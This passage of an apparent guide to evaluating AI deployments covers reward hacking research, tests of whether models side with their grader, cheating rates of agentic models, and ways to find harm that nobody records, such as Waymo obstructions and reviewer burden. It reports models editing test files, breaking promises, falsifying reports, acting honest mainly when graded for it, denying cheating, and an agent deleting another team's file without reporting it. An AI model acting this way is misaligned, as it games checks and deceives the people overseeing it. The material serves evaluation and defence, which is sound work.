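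Rewarding a model for cheating can have a similar effect. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the tests that check its code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 Anthropic study showing that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can lead to emergent misalignment. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The title of *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* indicates that the cheating need not be serious.

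One mitigation is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions openly allow the shortcut, so a model that takes it is no longer disobeying its developers. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy and cite later work which found that common interventions can leave the misalignment in place but confine it to particular contexts. An evaluator should therefore run tests unrelated to the training tasks twice, once as ordinary requests and once in the format of those tasks.

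### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that aims only for a high score and a model that does what its developers intend can behave identically during training, because the grader, the automatic process that scores responses, usually rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what the model had learned about the grader.

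They took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. The first copy's documents stated that the grader rewards one style of Python code and that users prefer another. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. None of the documents showed an AI system following either preference. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated a gap:

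gap = R(G prefers *f*, U prefers not-*f*) − R(G prefers not-*f*, U prefers *f*)

Here *R* is the share of solutions written in style *f*, G is the grader, and U is the group of users. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the users. The grader's and users' preferences need to conflict because, in earlier trials with only one preference, a model that learned what one party wanted tended to assume the others wanted it too, so the researchers could not tell whom it was trying to please.

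The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, so the growth was not simply due to later versions absorbing the documents better.

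The most striking result concerns honesty. In one task, an agent has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish. The documents for one copy stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the documents for the other copy reversed this:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
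|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the gap comes from the model acting more honestly when the grader was supposed to reward honesty. A developer who gave such a model an obvious honesty test might get a good result that did not hold anywhere else. A second task that pressured the agent to falsify a regulatory report showed a similar pattern.

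The evidence comes from one training run, and the versions had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because training on the documents may have had little effect on the model. The method requires retraining the model, which a bank that rents one usually cannot do in this way.

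Højmark and colleagues also used it to study how learning to cheat affects other behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks with a reward for passing the tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On a question of style unrelated to cheating, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The increase differed so much between the two models that a test on one model is a poor guide to the size of the effect in another.

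### Predicting which traits training will spread

Evaluators can sometimes see a shift coming. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it describes how a trait spreads if the animals that have it leave more offspring. In its simplest form:

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

For a model, *z* is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it does not, and *w* is how strongly training reinforces that response. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive when responses with the trait tend to earn more reward. In a simulation with a very simple model, the equation tracked the traits closely.

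Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. Nobody set out to reward flattery, but flattering answers receive an average reward of 0.6 and the rest receive 0.5. Each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, and the average reward is 0.52, so the share of flattering answers rises by 0.016 / 0.52, or about 3.1 percentage points, in the first round. If the rewards stay the same, that share reaches about 61% after ten rounds.

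Before training, an organisation can sample the model's current answers, label them for the traits it is worried about, and compare the rewards for answers with and without those traits. OpenAI, for example, could have checked whether agreeable answers drew more thumbs-up than blunt ones before it used those ratings as a reward signal.

A trait that appears in no responses cannot spread this way, but a very rare one can. With the same rewards, flattery that began in one answer in 10,000 would reach almost half of all answers after 50 rounds. A sample of 1,000 answers taken before training would have about a 90% chance of containing no flattery. The check before training therefore works for common traits but can miss rare ones, so the evaluator still has to test the finished model.

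### How often agents cheat now

The best public comparison comes from the security company Gray Swan, which launched a tracker of its own tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers cheating by 20 models that work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Combined with the figures that Faisal reports, it gives this range:

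| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One scenario shows harm to another team that the metric doesn't measure. An agent freed the requested space in a shared file store, but it did so by deleting a file that the other team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

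The scenarios took place in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, so the scores are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but chance may explain the order of neighbouring models. An average of about 4% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one of the 25 and never in the others. The difference matters a great deal to a buyer whose tasks resemble that one scenario, and Gray Swan publishes results for each environment. The company pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

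The tracker compares finished models, so it cannot show what made one of them cheat more than another. Its scores are also specific to its scenarios. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a different set of tests, on cybersecurity tasks, all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and warns that its rates are lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its search through records of past evaluations. People confirmed each case NIST reports, but the search may have overlooked others.

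Reading an agent's stated reasoning helps, but it isn't enough to catch all cheating. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating cases, which leaves 28% without one.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned it down. This can contaminate an evaluation whose test runs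 share a record of earlier work, because one cheat can raise the cheating rate in all later runs, and that rate will no longer describe an agent working alone.

### A test plan with near, far and fresh evaluations

A near evaluation uses the same task as the training but adds a check that the model can't see. A far evaluation uses tasks that have nothing to do with the training. A fresh evaluation consists of cases that nobody has used to tune the model or to choose between versions of it. For the bank that tunes its support assistant to reduce complaints, the plan might look like this:

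| Evaluation | What the bank tests | How it judges the result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, hidden check | Simulated customers with double charges or missing refunds | Compare the answer with the card record | Every version |
| Near, planted shortcut | Clear complaints that the assistant could file as "general enquiries" | Count each use of the shortcut in the log | Every version |
| Far | A customer who wants approval for an unwise investment; a contract to summarise | Reviewers who do not know which version answered | Before and after tuning |
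| Fresh | New conversations, written after tuning has ended | As for the near and far tests | Once, before launch |

The planted shortcut follows *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), which builds detectable loopholes into computer tasks so that a program can count instances of cheating without anyone's judgement. This method detects only cheating that uses the planted loopholes.

Hidden checks have limits too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy ways to cheat and compared three detection methods. An AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved on it only minimally. The bank should therefore have a person or another model read a sample of the conversations, whatever the result of the hidden check.

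Far tests are harder to choose because there are so many possibilities. Users' complaints about similar systems are one place to start. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, but only 6% as reward hacking. These percentages are a poor guide to how common each problem is, because nobody has verified the reports and people may notice reward hacking less readily than a deleted file. They do suggest that far tests should cover more than reward hacking.

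Any further training can alter a model, so a change between the two runs of a far test does not prove that the target metric caused it. As a control, the bank can tune a second copy on the same conversations but reward correct answers instead of fewer complaints. This requires one more tuning run. If both copies become more flattering, the complaints target probably did not cause the change.

If a fault does not appear in any of *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 300 clean runs that is 1%, so an assistant that handles 500,000 chats a month could still show the fault in 5,000 of them.

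When a near evaluation finds cheating, the bank can train the model not to do it. Penalising visible misbehaviour may also make it harder to see, so the bank should keep some of its checks out of training.

### Visible and hidden results before and after tuning

Suppose the bank runs the near evaluation on the same 400 simulated conversations before and after tuning. The visible check is whether the conversation ends without a complaint, which the tuning rewards. The hidden check is whether the assistant's answer matches the card record.

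| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Visible check: no complaint | 240 (60%) | 340 (85%) |
| Hidden check: correct answer | 220 (55%) | 248 (62%) |
| No complaint, but wrong answer | 40 | 100 |

The visible pass rate rose 25 points, from 60% to 85%, while the hidden pass rate rose 7 points, from 55% to 62%. The assistant has improved, but by much less than the visible rate suggests. The difference-in-differences, (85 − 60) − (62 − 55) = 18 points, is a better warning sign than the 23-point gap after tuning, because 5 points of that gap existed before tuning. Customers can accept a wrong answer even from an assistant that nobody has tuned to discourage complaints.

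Because the conversations are the same, the bank can count how many results changed. Suppose 58 went from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. The net gain is 28 conversations, with a standard error of about √(58 + 30), or 9.4. The 95% interval for the improvement is therefore about 2 to 12 points, and even its upper end is less than half the visible gain.

The last row of the table matters most to customers. Before tuning, 180 conversations ended with a wrong answer, and in 40 of them (22%) the customer left without complaining. After tuning, only 152 ended with a wrong answer, but in 100 of them (66%) the customer left without complaining, so the bank didn't hear about the error.

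These figures alone do not show that the assistant is cheating, because it may have become better at sounding helpful without getting better at checking accounts. To find out, someone has to read the 100 conversations, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. If most of them tell the customer to wait for a temporary hold to clear when the record shows a second charge, the bank will know which error to fix.

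### Why the fresh set has to stay fresh

Suppose the bank now tries ten repaired versions and keeps the one that scores highest on the hidden check. The check has then become a target metric itself. If all ten versions have a true pass rate of 62%, chance will typically move each score on 400 conversations by about 2.4 points. If the scores also vary independently, the best of the ten will average nearly 66%, a gain of almost four points from luck alone. On 400 fresh conversations, that version's expected score would be 62% again.

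Once the team has used the fresh set to repair the model, that set counts as a near evaluation, and the next launch needs a new set. The team must also keep the cases out of the training data and prevent the model from accessing them while it is working. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, and NIST found agents that solved evaluation tasks by using information they were not supposed to have.

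Writing fresh cases takes more time than any other part of the plan. If each conversation takes 15 minutes to write and check against an invented account, 400 of them take 100 hours, and a bank that updates its assistant every two months would need 600 hours a year. Using 100 conversations per update would reduce that to 150 hours, but chance would then move the score by about five points, so the test could detect only a large drop.

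## Finding harm that nobody records

Every count described so far depends on somebody recording the harm. A deployment can move harm to a place where nobody records it, and can also change how much of the harm people report.

The recorded number of harms is the true number multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a street has 100 crimes and victims report 20 of them. Extra patrols cut the true number to 87, but victims now see police more often and report 23% of crimes instead of 20%. The police again record 20 crimes, so the patrols appear to have achieved nothing. If an AI system discourages complaints, the recorded number falls even though the harm stays the same.

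### Asking people whether they reported

In Bogotá, a crime other than homicide entered the official data only if the victim traveled to one of 19 police stations and filed a formal report. In October 2016, as the extra patrols were ending, Blattman and colleagues had interviewers survey about 24,000 people, roughly ten on each of 2,399 street segments. About 27% of victims said they had reported the crime, and another 9% said they had tried and failed. The researchers estimate that official statistics contain only about a fifth of all crimes.

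To find out whether the programme had changed reporting, the researchers surveyed people on how likely they were to report a future crime, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 2.0 on control streets, 0.016 points higher on streets with extra patrols, and 0.035 points higher on streets with extra services. Both differences were about the size of their standard errors or smaller. The researchers concluded that they could use the police data.

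This is reassuring, but people often don't do what they say they will. An average of 2 out of 3 suggests that most people expect to report a crime, yet only about a quarter of the victims had done so. Comparing how often actual victims reported crimes on treated and control streets would be a more direct test. The interviewers also spoke only to people who were on the street, so they missed those who had started avoiding it. The survey covered few streets outside the experiment, so the citywide estimates of displaced crime rely only on police records.

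The bank could run a similar survey of customers in both of its regions, asking whether they had a problem with their account and whether they complained:

| Per 1,000 customers surveyed | Region without the assistant | Region with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Had a problem | 100 | 120 |
| Complained about it | 60 | 48 |
| Share of problems that led to a complaint | 60% | 40% |

Complaints are 20% lower with the assistant, but problems are 20% more common. The bank can be fairly sure that customers with the assistant complain less readily, because the 20-point gap is about three times its standard error. It can't be sure that problems are more common, because chance alone typically changes the difference between 100 and 120 by about 14.

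### Watching the street in Jersey City

Most evaluators look for displacement in data that someone else collected for another purpose. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) reports a study designed specifically to find it. The researchers chose two places in Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a street prostitution market and one with a drug market, and drew two rings around each. Police cracked down on the two sites but not on the rings.

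Observers then watched stretches of street in the targets and the rings for 20 minutes at a time, before, during and after the crackdown, and counted the offences and disorder they saw. They did this more than 6,000 times, for a total of over 2,000 hours. Fieldworkers also spent time in the neighbourhoods and interviewed offenders.

The crackdowns reduced crime at the target sites rather than just moving it nearby. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports evidence that the benefits spread to both catchment areas, where general disorder also fell.

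The interviews helped explain why offenders had stayed in the area. Women selling sex did not know the customers or the dangers in other places, and drug dealers risked violence if they sold on someone else's territory. But some offenders had started arranging meetings with customers in advance instead of waiting on the street, or had moved indoors. An offence that nobody sees and no customer reports will not appear in police records, so without the interviews this change would have looked like a fall in crime.

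It may also have affected the observers' counts. If a dealer who used to work in both the target site and the first ring starts making appointments, the observers will see fewer deals in both places, so some of the apparent diffusion of benefits could be hidden dealing. The interviews show that offenders changed their methods, but not how often. The study also covered only two markets, both of which depend on customers knowing where to go, so its result is compatible with the Bogotá finding that property crime seems to move.

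An organisation can watch its own catchment areas in the same way. The bank could send someone to sit with phone agents for 300 sessions of 20 minutes, or 100 hours. At three calls a session, that person would hear 900 calls. If the chat had failed a tenth of the callers, they would count about 90 such calls, give or take 9. They would also recognise many such calls that a keyword search of the agents' notes would miss.

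### What the crash figures for driverless cars establish

Sometimes people outside the organisation hold the missing records. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes a detailed comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo gives these rates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
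|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

This is strong evidence that the cars crash less. The first row represents 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common.

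The human figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall and 35% in San Francisco.

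To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to judge whether each crash was serious enough for a driver to report. They estimated that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars met that standard. Until the US government changed its rules in 2025, a company had to log a crash even when a car scraped its underside entering a car park. Anyone comparing raw totals from before and after the change could mistake the drop in reports for better driving. IIHS also points out that companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive. Waymo does so voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

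The comparison excludes freeways from its human benchmark and leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed. Waymo reasonably explains that police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact. But if a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash would not count against Waymo in these figures. Companies may still have to report such crashes to the government, so an evaluator could list them separately.

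### Harm without a crash

A car that blocks an ambulance usually touches nothing, so crash statistics omit it however long the delay. Fire crews and dispatchers notice these delays. Kerr (2023) reported in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* that the city's police and fire departments were objecting to the cars in 2023. The fire department kept its own log, and The Hustle's *Where there's smoke, there's an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire* gives a total of 55 incidents for part of that year. One car forced a fire engine to back up and take another route. Waymo and its competitor Cruise were both operating in the city then, so the total is not a count of Waymo's errors.

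More recently, several Waymo cars stalled at San Francisco intersections during a power cut on 20 December 2025. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency crews, and that one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. In Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance that was heading to a mass shooting. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes a statement that the incident "was resolved quickly without a significant impact to patient care".

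Cameras on Austin's school buses revealed another problem. By late November 2025, the school district had counted 19 cases that school year in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped bus. No child was hurt, so these cases did not affect the injury figures.

Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco on 5 November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, effective 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and that Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries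 or collisions.

Waymo's reply is relevant but weak evidence of safety. Even if each entry into a closure were independent, three harmless entries would be compatible with a chance of injury as high as 63% per entry. The three cars entered the same closure, so they provide even less information. The 82% figure doesn't show that entering closures is safe either, because it compares the cars with human drivers on ordinary streets.

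### Rates for the missing events

None of these incidents shows that driverless cars behave worse than human drivers. People also block fire engines and pass school buses, and a fire crew is much less likely to write a report about a badly parked van than about an empty car that ignores instructions. To compare the two, an evaluator needs to know how often each had the opportunity to cause the harm:

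| Event | Who holds the records | What to divide by | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked emergency crew | Fire and ambulance dispatchers | Emergency journeys through streets where the cars operate | Journeys delayed by human drivers, logged in the same way |
| Passing a stopped school bus | School districts with cameras | Times a driverless car met a stopped bus | Human drivers in the same footage |
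| Entering a road closure | Highway patrol and road contractors | Closures the cars approached | Human drivers at the same closures |

Whether the 19 school-bus violations are worse than human driving depends on how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met. Suppose human drivers who meet a stopped bus pass it illegally 0.5% of the time. Waymo's rate would be 0.95%, nearly twice as high, if its cars had met 2,000 stopped buses, but only 0.095%, less than a fifth of the human rate, if they had met 20,000. The company is probably best placed to supply that count, because its cars record what is around them.

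For emergency crews, the number of incidents matters less than the minutes lost. Dispatch systems often record when a crew sets off and when it arrives, so an evaluator could compare journey times on similar routes with and without a reported obstruction. This would miss the time a firefighter spends moving a stalled car after arriving, so crews would need to log that separately.

Most of these harms are side effects, since a driverless car that stalls in a power cut creates an obstruction rather than moving one from somewhere else. They fall largely on public employees, who are neither Waymo's passengers nor its staff. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation which found that city agencies, regulators and emergency responders were still struggling with the new problems the cars create.

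### The people who review AI-written code

In software, the burden can fall on other workers in the same project. A company that introduces an AI coding tool might count how many changes its programmers produce, but not the work of the people who read each change, ask for corrections and keep the code working.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects after the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Total output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors produced more, so an evaluator who counted only output would have seen a gain. But the code needed more rework, and the experienced developers at the core of each project reviewed 6.5% more code while writing 19% less of their own.

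The extra reviews probably don't explain the whole drop. If a core developer had split the week equally between reviewing and writing code, reviewing 6.5% more at the old pace would take only about a third of the time freed by writing 19% less. Developers might have spent the rest on harder reviews or rework, or they might have become less active for other reasons. Current tools do far more than suggest code, so the size of the effect may have changed.

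Automatic tests do not measure the burden on reviewers well. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluator METR asked four maintainers, who decide what enters an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests of a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers also rejected some human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and the AI agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would. The result therefore shows that code can pass the tests and still leave reviewers with a good deal to do, not that half of the agents' work was useless.

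Volunteers have no employer to record their hours, but some publish their own estimates. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. In *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025), he wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week, of which around 20% were worthless AI-generated text and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people typically dealt with each report, and each person spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it.

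If three people each spend an hour on every vulnerability report curl receives, two reports a week take about 312 hours a year. If 5% of the reports are genuine, the project finds about five vulnerabilities a year and spends about 60 hours reviewing reports for each one it finds. At 15%, which is closer to its earlier experience, it would spend about 20 hours. AI is not responsible for the whole difference, because people wrote many of the false reports. Curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, partly to discourage worthless ones. Stronger models may have raised the share of genuine reports since then, but the same few volunteers have to deal with those too.

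An organisation can look for this burden by recording the hours reviewers spend per accepted change and how long each change waits for a first review. It should also contact people who have stopped reviewing. A survey of current maintainers will miss anyone who quit over the workload, so it may show morale improving.

### Comparing the methods

Each way of finding unrecorded harm has its own blind spot, and usually some sign that reporting has changed:

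| Method | What it misses | How reporting bias may show |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' logs | Harm that their own work does not bring them into contact with | Entries jump when a new form or instruction arrives |
| Complaints | People who give up, or do not know that AI was involved | Complaints fall, but surveys find as many problems |
| Incident databases | Events that no journalist or contributor noticed | Entries follow news coverage more closely than use of the system |
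| Surveys | People who do not answer, and harm they do not know about | Response rates differ between treated and control groups |
| Interviews | How common a problem is | Everyone comes from the same group or describes the same famous case |
| Direct observation | Anything that happens elsewhere or out of sight | Behaviour changes when people notice the observer |
| Signal detection | Harm that nobody reports, and true rates | The signal appears just after publicity |

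A reliable record can become less reliable once money depends on it. In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor proposed fines for companies whose cars impede emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Fines may well improve the cars, but they would also give companies a reason to dispute entries in the fire department's log and the city a reason to add borderline ones, making the log less useful as an audit measure.

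Incident databases need care because their entries are often not separate events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that builds entries from news articles and uses AI to summarise them. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) also covers school-bus violations and traffic disruption. OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026) summarises multiple incidents that US regulators had documented. The Austin entry is dated seven weeks after the Texas Tribune's report on the ambulance, so a monthly chart of entries could put the event in the wrong month. Such databases are good for discovering kinds of harm that nobody had thought to count, but an evaluator who wants a number has to count the underlying events.

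### Estimating what two logs both missed

If two organisations keep separate logs of the same kind of event, the overlap can be used to estimate how many events neither recorded. Suppose a fire department logs 60 obstructions by driverless cars in a year, the company logs 40, and 20 obstructions appear in both logs. The company logged 20 of the department's 60, or a third. If it also logged a third of all obstructions, there were 120 in total. The two logs contain 80 different obstructions, which leaves about 40 that nobody recorded.

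The method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the logs are independent, which they seldom are. Long delays at major fires are likely to appear in both logs and brief delays in neither, so the true total is probably above 120. If the company copies the fire department's incident reports into its own log, the overlap will be artificially large and the estimate much too low.

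### Borrowing a method from drug safety

Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to medicines regulators. The regulators often do not know how many people took a drug or what share of its side effects were reported. To find problems without this information, they use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug.

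Suppose a financial regulator has received 2,000 complaints about banks' AI assistants:

| | Told to wait for a refund that never came | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This bank's assistant | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Other banks' assistants | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share for this bank by the share for the others:

PRR = (30/200) / (90/1,800) = 15% / 5% = 3

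The 95% interval for the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) runs from about 2.0 to 4.4. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios*, suggested treating a result as a signal when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. Here it is about 32, so this complaint passes easily.

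The ratio's main advantage is that it cancels out general differences in reporting. If this bank's customers were twice as likely to complain about everything, the bank would have 60 refund complaints out of 400, and the PRR would still be 3.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) does not correct for a change in reporting that affects only one kind of complaint. If a newspaper article about missing refunds led twice as many of this bank's customers to report them, 60 of its 230 complaints would be about missing refunds, and the PRR would rise to 5.2 even though the assistant had not changed. The regulator can check for this by comparing the dates of the problems with the dates of the complaints. A burst of complaints about refunds that went missing months before the article would suggest that publicity caused the increase.

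A surge in complaints about one problem can also hide an unrelated one. Suppose a faulty update locks customers out of the bank's app and produces 200 more complaints about the assistant. Refund complaints then make up 30 of 400, or 7.5%, and the PRR falls to 1.5. The refund problem is as common as before, but it no longer counts as a signal. The regulator could avoid this by recalculating the ratio without the lockout complaints.

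The PRR indicates which complaints to investigate first. A PRR of 3 for refund complaints does not mean that this bank's customers are three times as likely to lose a refund, because refunds also make up a larger share of complaints when the bank's assistant causes unusually few complaints of other kinds. Investigators need the bank's own records of how many refunds its assistant promised and how many customers received them.

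## Reaching a verdict and writing it into an impact assessment

By this stage the bank could have complaint counts from two regions, a customer survey, card records, a log of staff hours and a warning from its regulator. Someone has to turn these into a finding. The evaluator should choose the questions before seeing the results, as with the routes and the weights.

### From measurements to a finding

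Suppose the bank also has weekly figures and knows what each complaint was about. Five questions then lead to a verdict:

| Question | The bank's evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the target metric improve? | 120 fewer chat complaints than expected (interval 47 to 193) | Yes |
| Did harm rise where the bank had predicted? | 110 more phone and branch complaints than expected (52 to 168) | Yes |
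| Is the timing right? | The rise began in the week of the launch | Yes |
| Could something else explain it? | Almost all of the rise concerns subjects the assistant handles | Probably not |
| Is the total better or worse? | 10 fewer complaints (103 fewer to 83 more) | Unknown |

If the target metric has not improved, a rise elsewhere is not displacement, though it may be a side effect.

How soon a harm shows up after launch depends on where customers take their complaints. Customers whose problems aren't solved in the chat will phone within days, but they will dispute a charge only after their next statement. If card disputes jump in the week of the launch, the assistant is probably not the cause. Outages provide another check. If the assistant fails for three days and staff take over the chat, phone complaints from that week's chat users should drop if the assistant is causing them.

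The evaluator can test other explanations by working out what each one predicts. A national rise in fees would increase complaints in both regions, so the comparison with the control region already accounts for it. Branch closures in only the treated region would not affect the control region, but they would increase complaints about everything, including mortgages, which the assistant does not handle. Mortgage complaints are therefore what epidemiologists call a negative control, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect.

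Suppose 120 of the 200 phone and branch complaints before the launch were about card payments, and 80 were about mortgages and other subjects the assistant doesn't handle. The control region's trend predicts 108 and 72 after the launch, but the actual figures are 214 and 76. Card payments account for 106 of the 110 extra complaints, so branch closures are an unlikely cause. A fault in the region's card terminals would explain the figures as well as the assistant does, so the bank should check its fault log.

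The verdict is that the assistant moved complaints to the phone and branches, and that nobody knows yet whether it reduced the total.

### Reporting that nothing was found

Suppose phone and branch complaints in the treated region had ended at 190 instead of 290. That is 10 more than expected, with an interval from 44 fewer to 64 more. "We found no displacement" would be true but misleading, because more than half of the 120 complaints that left the chat could have moved to phone and branch without the bank detecting it.

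Before the launch, the bank could have calculated the smallest displacement it was likely to detect. By convention, this is the effect that a study has an 80% chance of finding statistically significant. It equals about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80% chance. If no complaints move between channels, the standard error for the phone and branches is about 27.6, so the smallest detectable displacement is 2.8 × 27.6, or 77 complaints, which is 64% of the gain in the chat.

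If the bank would regard 30 moved complaints a month as serious, one month of data on each side of the launch is too little to tell whether that many moved. The standard error of a monthly average shrinks with the square root of the number of months, so the bank needs about seven months of data before the launch and seven after, since (77/30)² ≈ 6.6.

Once the results are in, the interval matters more than the planned figure, because it is calculated from those results. The bank can report no serious displacement if the upper end of the interval is below 30 and the bank chose that limit in advance. Otherwise it should give the estimate, the interval and the smallest displacement it was likely to detect. It should also list the places where it looked, since a null result for the phone line doesn't rule out displacement to card disputes.

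### Testing many catchment areas at once

With eight independent catchment areas and no displacement at all, the chance that at least one will pass a 5% significance test is 34%. Suppose the bank gets these results:

| Catchment area | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and branches | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| Reopened cases | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Card disputes | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Manual corrections | 0.030 | 0.025 |
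| Ombudsman | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Closed accounts | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| Email | 0.45 | 0.044 |
| Social media | 0.70 | 0.050 |

Without correction, five areas show a significant rise. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, giving a limit of 0.00625, and only the phone and branches still show a significant rise. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows a few false alarms but limits their expected share among the areas it flags. It ranks the p-values and gives the *k*th smallest a limit of 0.05*k*/8. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then flags that area and every area with a smaller p-value. Here, those are the three areas with the smallest p-values.

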